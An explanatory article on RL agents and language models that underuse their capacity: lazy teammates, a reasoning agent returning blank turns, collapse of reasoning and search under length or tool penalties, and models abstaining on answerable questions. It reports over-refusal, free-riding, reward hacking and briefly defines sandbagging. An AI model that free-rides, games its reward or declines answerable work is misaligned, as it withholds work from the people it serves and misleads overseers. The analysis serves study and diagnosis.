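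Sometimes an agent leaves capacity unused because it never encountered that capacity in training. *Explainable AI* (2019) reports that agents trained on small household batteries did poorly on large ones because they had never seen the extra states a large battery can reach. Agents trained on large batteries did not have this problem with small ones.

This evidence does not include a comparison of the share of capacity a trained agent used with the share the best policy would use under the same rewards. So for a single agent, the claim that a small step cost can leave half the capacity unused is based on the arithmetic.

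### Why a teammate learns to stay idle

The evidence is better for teams, where researchers have counted what each agent contributes. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together and often receive the same team reward. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) repeatedly found that one agent did the work while the other stayed inactive, which they named the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*.

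Suppose two robots carry parcels through a narrow doorway. The first has learned to deliver 10 per episode. The second still moves more or less at random and gets in the way, so the team delivers only 8 when the second robot tries to help and 10 when it stands aside. Two skilled robots would deliver 18, but the second robot needs practice to become skilled. Because every episode of practice lowers the team reward by 2, it learns to stand aside instead.

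The idle robot's problem resembles that of driving agents that learn not to move. Unlike a parked car, which earns nothing, the robot receives the full reward for its teammate's deliveries, so its rewards give no sign that idleness is a failure. The problem can also occur without a penalty for each step.

Sunehag and colleagues take a similar example from an earlier thesis on robot football. Two players learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one becomes better at shooting. The result is worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to avoid shooting.

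Designers can train a team in two simple ways, and both have trouble with unused capacity. One is to use a centralized learner, which treats the team as one large agent and chooses everyone's actions together. If each agent has eight actions, as in the experiments of Sunehag and colleagues, two agents have 64 joint actions and four have 4,096. They first describe the problem in a centralized learner, where one agent stayed active while the other did nothing.

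Independent learners each learn on their own from the shared team reward. An agent therefore receives rewards for things its teammates did out of its sight, and it can't tell them from the effects of its own actions. If the agents' contributions to the reward vary independently and have equal variance, the variance of the team reward is proportional to the number of agents. An agent in a team of ten then needs ten times as many episodes as it would alone to measure the effect of its own actions equally well.

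### Splitting the team's value

Sunehag and colleagues' remedy is to learn how much of the expected team reward belongs to each agent. They assume that the value of a joint action is roughly a sum of separate values:

$$Q\big((h_1,\dots,h_d),(a_1,\dots,a_d)\big) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{d} \tilde Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far, $a_i$ is its next action, and $d$ is the number of agents. Training compares only the sum with the team reward. But each term depends on one agent's observations, so training tends to assign a reward to the term of the agent whose observations predict it. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest $\tilde Q_i$. Together these actions maximize the sum, so the agents no longer need a central controller.

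The experiments used pairs of agents in small mazes, where each agent could see only two squares to either side and four ahead. In Fetch, the team earned 3 points when either agent picked up an object at the far side and 5 when it brought the object back. The agents do best by alternating, with one arriving at the pickup point as the other gets home. In Switch, the agents had to swap ends through narrow corridors without blocking each other. Different maps and a third game, Checkers, brought the total to seven tasks. Each type of agent had ten runs of 50,000 episodes on every task.

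Agents with value decomposition did much better than independent and centralized learners. In Fetch, the separate values also made sense. One agent's value rose just before that agent dropped off an object, although the rewards didn't indicate which agent had earned them.

Value decomposition alone did not remove the problem. A lazy agent still appeared on the Fetch map with a single corridor, where the agents easily obstruct each other. Sharing network weights between the two agents solved this. Agents with identical weights act the same way in the same situation, so one can't become an expert while the other learns to do nothing. Adding a label identifying each agent's role worked perfectly on this map.

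Sharing weights can work poorly when agents should behave differently. In Checkers, one player earned the team 10 points for each apple and lost 10 for each lemon, while the other earned or lost only 1. The second player should clear a path by eating lemons and leave the apples to its partner. It would look lazy if judged by the number of apples it ate, even though it is helping the team. Agents with shared weights did poorly on this task, which Sunehag and colleagues attribute to the tenfold difference in rewards.

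The sum also has no term for two agents acting together. Suppose both agents receive a reward of 1 if they both lift a box, 0 if neither does, and −0.2 if only one does. If the teammate lifts one time in ten, lifting has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.08, while leaving the box alone has one of 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02. Separate values learned from this experience favour leaving it, and both agents can learn to do nothing. Lifting has the higher expected reward only if the teammate lifts more than one time in seven.

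### Tests of who earned the reward

Another way to divide the credit is to ask what the team would have earned without each agent. Ayvaz, Cheng and Shen (2023) did this in simulated traffic in *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained several cars to test a self-driving car by provoking a collision with it. A car far from the collision shouldn't get credit, because the collision would have happened without it.

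Let $R_{-i}(s)$ be the discounted reward the other cars would go on to collect if car $i$ vanished in state $s$. Apart from a scaling factor, Ayvaz and colleagues add to the team reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma R_{-i}(s') - R_{-i}(s)$$

A second network learns to estimate $R_{-i}$, since simulating every disappearance to the end would take too long. In the reported results, the cars were considerably better at causing crashes than cars trained on a shared reward alone or on separate rewards.

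The added term has the form the shaping theorem requires, with $R_{-i}$ as the potential, so it doesn't change which policy is best for car $i$ as long as the other cars' policies stay fixed. It can make a car's usefulness show up earlier in training.

Pina, De Silva and Artaud, at Loughborough University, tried a more direct method for independent learners. Each agent multiplies the team reward by a factor $c_i$, which is 1 if a test finds that the agent helped to cause the reward and 0 otherwise:

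$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + \alpha\left[c_i\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')\right]$$

An idle agent no longer gains from its teammates' successes.

*Learning Independently from Causality in Multi-Agent Environments* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2023) includes an experiment in a simulated warehouse. Four agents had 300 steps to move boxes, and each box needed two carriers. Every agent received 2 points when a pair lifted a box, 5 when it reached the right station, and −5 when it reached a decoy. An agent passed the causal test if the team reward was positive and the agent was carrying a box at that moment or just before.

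Over six runs, the agents with the causal test earned much more reward than ordinary independent learners. In an episode the researchers examined closely, one ordinary learner carried almost no boxes, while all four agents with the test carried about the same number. The researchers point out that an agent that carries almost no boxes would also be useless on another team.

Taken literally, however, the test also sets $c_i = 0$ whenever the team reward is negative, so the improved agents never receive the −5 penalty for using the decoy, or the small step penalties in two of the researchers' other tasks. Some of the improvement may come from removing these penalties.

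The test also relies on the designer knowing what counts as a contribution. In Checkers, a test that credited only the player eating the apple would give no credit to the player who cleared the path by eating lemons.

For Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, the next step was to have a neural network learn the test. It looked at recordings of successful episodes and predicted which agents' observations had a causal link to the team reward. The researchers then compared its answers with their own hand-written tests:

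| Task | Agreement | Credit given wrongly | Credit withheld wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey, catching moving prey in pairs | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Lumberjacks, felling trees that may need several agents | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| StarCraft battle, three against three | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| StarCraft battle, five against five | 87% | 12% | 1% |

Most errors gave credit to an agent that hadn't earned it. Pina and colleagues consider these errors less harmful, because the agent then learns from the team reward as usual. But the method is supposed to catch these agents, and in two tasks it often missed them. The hand-written tests are also lenient. In Predator-Prey, an agent gets credit if it could see any prey just before a capture, even if it took no part in the capture.

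Even so, the learned test got all five agents to take part in a version of the five-against-five battle with fewer rewards. Among the ordinary learners, only two of the five ever fired, and the other three roamed around. *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier short paper by the same researchers, had found similarly uneven contributions in Predator-Prey and Lumberjacks. In Lumberjacks, agents with the hand-written test learned more slowly than QMIX, a later method that also splits the team's value, but they eventually caught up.

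According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control* (2023), a related method, LAIES, defines fully lazy agents by the causal effect of their actions on states outside themselves rather than by reward. The definition extends to whole teams, which is useful when rewards are so rare that no agent has received one yet.

### A language model that handed in blank turns

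Lazy agents have also appeared among language models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a method that trains two agents to solve mathematics problems together. A planning agent breaks the problem into steps, and a reasoning agent carries them out. They take turns until the planner declares the work finished, and both learn only from whether the final answer is right.

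In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner accounted for the two Ls but not the two Es, and calculated 2,520 by itself instead of the correct 1,260. The reasoning agent returned a blank response, then repeated 2,520 after the planner declared the work finished. In other cases the reasoning agent summarized or copied what the planner had written.

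Zhang and colleagues measured each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed. A small change means that the turn had little influence. The measure doesn't distinguish good influence from bad, because a misleading turn may also change the predictions a great deal.

They compared three settings on MATH500, a set of 500 problems:

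| Setting | Influence of the reasoning agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Substantial, like the planner's | 75.0% |
| After ReMA training | Much lower than the planner's | 74.4% |
| After ReMA training, with prompts against trivial replies | Closer to the planner's, but lower than before training | 75.6% |

The prompts told the reasoning agent never to reply with a blank and the planner to leave the final calculation to its partner. The scores differ by only 0.6 points, or three problems, which is too little to conclude much from. The loss of influence is stronger evidence. Over a longer training run, influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero.

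This surprised Zhang and colleagues, because the agents act in sequence and a poor turn makes the next one harder. The agents also shared weights, which had eliminated laziness in Fetch. But the two agents had different prompts, and a prompt, like a role label, lets one set of weights produce a busy planner and an idle partner.

### Did shorter conversations cause the blanks?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the training algorithm. It makes many attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an advantage, which is positive if the attempt did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse. It then divides the effect of each turn by $T$, the number of turns in the attempt, so that long conversations don't dominate:

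$$g_t = \frac{1}{T}\,Z_t$$

Here $Z_t$ is the change that turn $t$ would otherwise make to the model's weights. Suppose two attempts reach the right answer, one in two turns and one in six. If their $Z_t$ are of similar size, each turn of the short attempt has three times as much effect on the weights. During the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied turns were shorter than the others. Training could therefore favour blank turns even without a penalty on the number of turns, like those designers impose on length or tool use.

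But the same division applies to wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues write that a short failure is penalized less than a long one, but their formula implies the opposite, because dividing by a smaller $T$ enlarges negative advantages as well as positive ones. If short and long attempts succeed equally often, their advantages each average about zero, and the extra encouragement and discouragement cancel out. The division should produce a lasting preference for short conversations only if they already succeed more often than longer ones. The theorem compares attempts with equal rewards, so it doesn't show whether they do.

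The explanation for the idle footballer may also apply here. Once the planner does the calculation itself, its partner can leave a turn blank without doing harm on most problems, and might introduce a mistake by contributing.

### Credit for turns that matter

The remedy, called Dr. MAMR, has three parts. It stops dividing by $T$. It also adds a reward for influence, which it estimates by hiding a turn and checking how much the probability of the next turn changes. A single conversation gives a noisy estimate, so it averages the result over turns with nearly the same meaning in other attempts. (As printed, the formula gives influential turns the lower score, which is presumably a sign error.)

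The last part lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again, because more active agents have longer conversations and more chances to build on a mistake. A restart gets a reward of +1 if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely, and −1 if it does the reverse. The untrained model rarely restarted, so the researchers first trained it on examples in which GPT-4o had inserted faulty steps followed by a restart.

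The table gives average scores on seven sets of mathematics problems for three sizes of model:

| Model size (parameters) | One agent, trained alone | Pair trained with ReMA | Pair trained with Dr. MAMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7% | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| 7 billion | 55.1% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| 14 billion | 58.1% | 57.2% | 62.5% |

At every model size, the pair trained with ReMA did worse than one agent working alone. With Dr. MAMR, the pair did better than the single agent on average, and the reasoning agent's influence rose during training instead of vanishing. The largest single agent still did slightly better than the pair on two of the seven test sets, both relatively easy.

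Removing any one part of the method lowered the middle-sized model's scores on all four problem sets tested. On the AMC23 competition problems, the full method scored 62.5%, compared with 55.0% with the division by $T$ restored, 52.5% without the reward for influence and 57.5% without restarts. These differences are a few problems each, and the scores measure correct answers, not idleness. Still, the division and the missing credit both seem to matter, even if the theorem doesn't fully explain why.

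Dr. MAMR also made training more stable. It avoided the collapses that occurred with ReMA, where the middle-sized model's reward dropped to zero after 150 training steps and the smallest model collapsed after 20.

Zhang and colleagues also tried having a separate model score every turn, which seems an obvious way to discourage blanks, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking. However, their formula adds the score to the ratio of the new policy to the old one instead of to the reward, and that alone might have destabilized training.

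A reward for using more agents can fail too, because a coordinating agent can earn a bonus for parallel work by starting extra agents that do nothing useful. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, calls this pseudo-parallelism and lists it among five recurring failures in teams of language models, along with free-riding under a shared reward.

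## Language models that answer, search or reason less than they could

Even without a partner to do the work for it, a language model may cut its reasoning short, answer from memory when it could have searched, or reply "I don't know" to a question it could have answered. Such behavior differs from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it can, for example to conceal a dangerous skill.

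In reinforcement learning for language models, an episode is usually one attempt at a question. At each step the model produces a token, a word or part of a word. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Many trainers also subtract a small amount for each token or search. A penalty per token is a time penalty with an early exit, because the model can end the episode at any point by answering. A penalty per search is an action penalty.

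### What 1,000 more tokens must achieve

The rule for trading steps against risk also applies here, with tokens as the steps. Since a right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one, a longer attempt is better only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the total penalty for its extra tokens. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, 1,000 more tokens must raise that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

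On easy questions that is a sensible demand. Reasoning models often keep checking an answer they already have, and *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that a model can lose 90% of its reasoning and still get the right answer. Hard questions are different, because early in training even a long attempt rarely succeeds. The next table uses invented figures for one hard question and a charge of 0.0001:

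| Attempt | Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Return if every attempt is charged | Return if only right answers are charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick guess | 200 | 1% | −0.01 | 0.0098 |
| Full attempt, early in training | 8,000 | 5% | −0.75 | 0.0100 |
| Full attempt, after practice | 8,000 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 |

With practice, the full attempt would be the best choice. But if the trainer penalizes every attempt, the full attempt beats the guess only once it succeeds more than 79% of the time, and a model that has switched to guessing gets no practice at full attempts. It is stuck, like the driving agent that learned to stay parked. If the trainer applies the penalty only to right answers, the full attempt is better once it succeeds 4.9% of the time.

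The training algorithm can make this worse. Much of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which, like the algorithm that trained the planner and its idle partner, compares each attempt with others at the same question. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose a group contains two wrong attempts, one with 4,000 tokens and one with 4,100. Their rewards are −0.40 and −0.41, a difference of only 0.01, but dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of +1 and −1. A right and a wrong answer of equal length would get the same advantages. In a larger group with as many right answers as wrong ones, the standard deviation is about 0.5, and a 100-token difference in length changes an advantage by only 0.02.

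Groups of attempts with no right answer are common on hard questions. If each attempt succeeds 5% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 contain only wrong answers. When the reward depends only on correctness, these groups have little effect on training. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found little signal for improving on questions where all 16 sampled attempts failed. Adding a length penalty gives these groups a strong training signal, but it only favors shorter attempts.

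### A model that stopped reasoning

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, measured the effect on Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model. They trained it on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps with groups of 16 attempts. In one run, the reward was 1 for a right answer minus $0.3\,\ell/L$, where $\ell$ was the length of the attempt in tokens and $L$ was the limit of 8,192. At that rate, 1,000 more tokens must add 3.7 percentage points. They also designed an adaptive penalty, ACOER, which the last column shows:

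| Test set | Before training | Fixed penalty | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8%, 5,553 tokens | 68.0%, 561 tokens | 88.4%, 2,134 tokens |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4%, 7,958 tokens | 40.2%, 965 tokens | 78.1%, 3,509 tokens |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3%, 9,579 tokens | 32.5%, 1,222 tokens | 55.3%, 5,177 tokens |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0%, 13,298 tokens | 0.0%, 1,810 tokens | 36.7%, 8,922 tokens |

Was the model with the fixed penalty simply doing what its reward function asked? We can check by working out its return from these figures. On MATH-500, it has an average return of 0.66, compared with 0.68 before training. The ACOER model has 0.81 under the same fixed penalty, and it also comes out ahead on the other three test sets. So the reward function favoured much longer reasoning than the model ended up with, and the collapse was a failure of learning. (The test conditions differed from training,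 so these returns are approximate.)

Some of the shortening was a good response to the penalty. After 400 steps, the run with the fixed penalty had shortened its MATH-500 answers to 3,279 tokens with a loss of only 2 points of accuracy, which raised its return to 0.75. Over the next 800 steps, the amount deducted for tokens fell by another 0.10, but the reward for correct answers fell by 0.19.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to groups in which every answer is wrong. They say the advantages in these groups grow without limit when the lengths are nearly equal, but the advantages are bounded. With two attempts of different lengths they are always +1 and −1, and in a group of 16 none can exceed about 3.9. The persistent push towards shorter answers is enough to explain a collapse. Lee and colleagues also report collapses with much weaker penalties on wrong answers, but the formula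 they print for those runs penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, so those results are hard to interpret.

Applying the length penalty only to correct answers helped in one of two runs that differed only in their random seed. One run finished at 84.4% on MATH-500 with 2,255 tokens, while the other fell to 59.6% with 591. The second run again earned less of the reward it was trained on than the untrained model did. When every answer in a group is correct, their rewards again differ only by length, and a model that has started to shorten its answers can shorten them too much.

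### Penalties that depend on the question

ACOER also rewards brevity only in right answers, but it compares each answer's length with a running average of recent right answers instead of a fixed limit. It raises the weight on brevity by 2% at a time while accuracy holds up, and cuts it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more. On the hardest fifth of the difficulty scale in MATH-500, the model's accuracy still fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, while its answers shrank from 8,404 to 3,986 tokens. That trade is worthwhile if saving a token is worth more than about 0.000009 of a right answer, which may be true for someone paying for the computing but not for someone who needs the hard problems solved.

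Other methods, such as those in *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) and *PACE* (2026), make the token penalty depend on how often the model solves each question during training. In the invented example, multiplying the penalty by a 5% success rate would reduce it from 0.78 to 0.039 for the 7,800 extra tokens. The full attempt raises the chance of success by 0.04, so it would be very slightly better than the guess.

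The drawback is that the length penalty almost disappears on questions the model never solves, so the model can ramble on them. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) addresses this by applying the full penalty to any attempt that hits the length limit without finishing. It applies no penalty to answers that stay well below the limit, and for right answers close to it, the penalty shrinks as the question gets harder. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) sets separate target lengths for three levels of difficulty and adjusts them as the model changes. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a cruder safeguard in a method called Short-RL, which can switch the penalty off whenever accuracy drops.

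These methods address a known weakness of length penalties that are the same for easy and hard problems. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) lists this mismatch between penalty and difficulty as one of two reasons why simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correctness often makes models worse.

Very short answers can also appear without a length penalty. *Reasoning Under 1 Billion* (2025) describes a half-billion-parameter model whose answers to school mathematics problems shrank to as few as 10 tokens. Its reward for giving a whole number rose sharply at the same time, because the model had learned to write little except digits.

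### Models that stop searching

Penalties for tool calls address a real problem, because models make calls they don't need. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that models search repeatedly for answers to unanswerable questions. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of long tasks that require tools, and judged that 68% of the calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

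Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and loses 0.05 for each search. Three searches are then worthwhile only if they raise its chance of a right answer by more than 15 percentage points. A skilled model whose accuracy rises from 40% to 70% when it searches should do so. An untrained model that writes poor queries and gains only 5 points gets more reward by answering from memory, but if it stops searching, it will never learn to write better queries. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training may produce models that avoid tools for this reason.

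Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, and partway through training it drifted towards making no tool calls at all. Once every attempt in a group makes no calls, GRPO cannot correct the habit because it has no attempts with calls to compare them against. GAIA tasks involve searching the web, retrieving pages and reading files, so making no calls is unlikely to be the best policy under any modest penalty for calls.

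Their alternative multiplies the value of the answer by an efficiency factor:

$$U = 1 + 0.5\,\tanh\big(\gamma\,(1-u)\big), \qquad u = \frac{\text{calls}}{\text{budget}} + (\text{share of evidence missed})$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how steeply the factor falls as $u$ rises, and repeated calls count twice. The budget is an estimate, made before training, of how many calls the task needs. With a budget of 4 and $\gamma = 1$, a right answer that finds all the evidence in 2 calls has $u = 0.5$ and scores 1.23, while one that takes 8 calls scores 0.62. A lucky guess with no calls misses all the evidence, so $u = 1$ and it scores 1, the same as an answer that used the whole budget. Guessing without a search therefore no longer scores higher than searching efficiently. Ye and colleagues also add a successful recorded attempt to every group, so each group always has one example of tools leading to an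 answer.

None of their three models collapsed with this reward. On GAIA, five of the six versions they tested solved more tasks than the untrained model while making fewer calls, and the sixth solved as many with 58.6% fewer calls. But on four other sets of questions, both versions of the 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls and lost some accuracy.

In earlier work on optimal tool calls (OTC), *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* (Wang, 2025) reports up to 68.3% fewer calls at comparable accuracy, and an increase of up to 215.4% in "tool productivity". The second measure can be misleading because it divides accuracy by the average number of calls. A model that gets 5% of questions right and makes one call in every ten questions scores 50.

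*AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) reports results on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition questions. A model trained without the penalty on calls got 23.3% right with 2.3 calls per question, and one trained with OTC got 20.0% right with 1.1. Productivity, the number of correct answers per call, rose by 80% while accuracy fell. The fall is only one question, so it may be chance. If it is real, OTC made the right trade wherever avoiding a call is worth more than about 0.03 of a correct answer.

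Fang and Sun's own method penalizes tool calls only when an attempt is correct and more than a fifth of the attempts at that question succeed. In their larger model, calls on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per question, and accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On the harder AIME 2024, calls fell less, from 2.02 to 1.45 per question, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%. On AMC23, accuracy fell by 2.4 points.

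They also limit how much the penalty for calls can change an attempt's advantage. Without a limit, when every attempt in a group is right, those with more calls than average get negative advantages, so training discourages right answers. Their formula still allows negative advantages in that case but keeps them small.

Simpler methods can also protect useful calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) penalizes only calls above an allowance based on a worked solution. *LightSearcher* (2025) penalizes only searches beyond the fewest that have ever produced a good answer to the same question. One lucky guess from memory could set that number to zero for the rest of training. Ye and colleagues avoid this kind of drift by fixing their budgets in advance.

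Penalizing tool calls can also improve accuracy. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims against figures and tables. Adding an OTC-style efficiency term reduced tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example and raised accuracy by 4.24 and 5.14 points on two test sets. A drop in tool calls is therefore evidence of excessive caution only if accuracy also falls.

### When "I don't know" is the best answer

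A model that may decline a question has a sure option and a gamble. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $w$. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering has an expected return of $p - (1-p)\,w$, which is above 0 when

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and if a wrong answer loses 9, when it is more than 90% sure. These thresholds are the indifference points, where answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

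If a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer, a model maximizes its expected score by always answering. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring is one reason models confidently state plausible falsehoods. Nine of the ten widely used tests they checked mark each answer simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess.

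Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a threshold $t$ and a matching penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for errors, so that a model can adjust its caution to the task. For a threshold of 75% the formula gives a penalty of 3. (They print 2, which corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.)

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with three-valued rewards. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, a model with 8 billion parameters almost never abstained on CRAG, a set of factual questions for which it could consult retrieved documents. It got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong. They then kept −1 for wrong answers and tried three rewards for abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$, the threshold becomes $(a+w)/(1+w)$:

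| Reward for abstaining | Confidence threshold | Abstained | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% |

The abstention in the last row is a good response to the reward, since that model has the highest return of the three when abstaining earns 0.5. Compared with the model in the middle row, it gives 6.1 fewer right answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. About 63% of the answers it withheld would therefore have been right, which is between the two thresholds, as the rule predicts. Wei and colleagues call this abstention excessive, and it is if the designer values a right answer as much as avoiding a wrong one.

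The model in the first row answered too often to maximize its own reward. It would have had a slightly higher return if it had behaved like the model in the second row, which gave 7.5 fewer wrong answers and 1.1 fewer right ones.

Models can also learn to abstain too often when they are trained without a reward function. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning as a baseline. This method replaces the example answers to questions a model can't solve with "I don't know", then trains the model to copy the examples. Before training, the model solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems in GSM8K. After R-Tuning on factual questions, it solved 2.4% of the GSM8K problems and declined to answer 91.3%.

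### The abstention trap

The same three-valued reward (+1, 0 and −1) can push a model into refusing every question. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Every attempt then earned 0, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped.

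Gao and colleagues trace this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstaining always earns the higher reward in these groups, and early in training they outnumber the other groups that affect abstention. Training therefore encourages the model to abstain before it has had time to improve its answers. With larger batches, the problem was milder.

The proposed remedy, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of attempts at the same question. Abstaining loses 1 point, like a wrong answer, if at least one attempt is right, and earns 1 point if none is. In the first stage of training, half the questions give no extra credit for abstaining, to encourage the model to keep answering. When all the first-stage questions were of this kind, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again, because it no longer produced any abstentions for the second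 stage to reward.

The results on Natural Questions let us compare the returns, with +1 for right and −1 for wrong:

| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Return per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 |
| Llama, fixed three-valued reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, before training | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −21.5 |
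| Qwen, fixed three-valued reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 2.1 |

A model that refuses everything has a return of 0. That is higher than the return of either untrained model, which explains why training can lead to total refusal, but much lower than the 26.0 that Llama could reach. Total refusal was therefore a failure of learning. Llama's milder caution under the fixed reward was also a small failure, because about 60% of the extra answers that KARL produced were right.

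The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on this reward than the version trained with KARL, even though it declined 83% of the questions and its right answers fell by almost half. Only 43% of the extra answers KARL produced were right, below the 50% threshold, so declining those questions was correct. A designer who finds this model useless could lower the penalty for wrong answers.

The conclusion is different for TriviaQA, an easier set of questions that Gao and colleagues did not use for training. The cautious Qwen model had a return of 30.6 on it, compared with 34.3 with KARL. It kept too much of its caution on questions it was more likely to get right.

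Outsiders can usually see only the behaviour of released models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science and let them abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained on 36.1% to 48.5% of questions, and ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0%. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, so most of the abstaining did not depend on whether a right answer was available. These figures could result from a high confidence threshold for answering or from inaccurate estimates of what the model knows. To distinguish between these explanations, we would need to know how often the models would have been right on the questions they declined.

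## How designers notice the behaviour, find its cause and correct it

Developers can make a language model answer the questions it declined and measure how often it is right. But a cautious policy rarely gives them a reason to run this test.

### Why caution is easy to miss

Take the delivery robot that slips on 2 crossings in 100 and has wrongly settled on the path:

| | What it learned: take the path | Best policy: cross the yard |
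|---|---|---|
| Average return | 8.8 | 9.2 |
| Smashed parcels per 100 trips | 0 | 2 |
| Steps per trip | 12 | 4 |

During training, the average return climbs and levels off at 8.8 while the number of smashed parcels falls to zero, so training appears to have succeeded. The designer doesn't know that the best possible return is 0.4 higher. The trips are three times as long as necessary, but the designer will see this only if the program logs their length.

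It therefore helps to log whatever a cautious agent would underuse or overuse. For a robot, this could be steps per trip, parcels per load and time spent standing still. For a language model, it could be tokens, searches and refusals. PyTorch's checklist *Things to consider when debugging RL* also recommends tracking each component of the reward separately, because an agent may settle on the one that is easiest to earn. For example, a robot that gets a perfect score for smooth movement but none for progress has probably stopped moving.

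The return of a do-nothing policy is also useful for comparison. In the abstention experiments, refusing every question earned a return of 0, which was better than the untrained models' scores. That result is less impressive given that a program that only prints "I don't know" gets the same return.

Designers should also measure the outcome they want separately from the reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on Riverraid, a game in which a plane flies along a river. In one version, they rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. A designer who also tracked the game's own score would notice the problem, because the plane earns points by passing checkpoints and a stationary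 plane passes none.

Watching a few episodes is enough to spot a car that stays parked, but it is less reliable for spotting milder caution. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that use language models to write and revise reward functions. In a small study in the paper, two researchers watched videos of trained robots and rated how well they had completed their tasks. The ratings agreed well with the benchmark scores for robot arms (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly for robots that care for patients (0.36) and for humanoid robots (0.26). Success in the patient-care and humanoid tasks depends on things that are hard to see, such as contact force or the speed of an awkward gait. A viewer could just as easily miss that a robot is walking at half the speed it could manage.

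### Eight checks on a reward function

A designer can find some faults before training. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for this purpose and applied them to published work on self-driving cars. Of the 19 publications they reviewed, they examined 10 in detail, and they usually had to write to the researchers for missing information.

| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of a result, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
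| Preference order | People prefer one trip and the reward function ranks another higher |
| Indifference points | The reward function accepts more or less risk than people do |
| Loopholes | The agent has a bad habit that raises its return |
| Missing outcomes | No reward measures something that people care about |
| Double counting | Two rewards measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the numbers until the agent did well |
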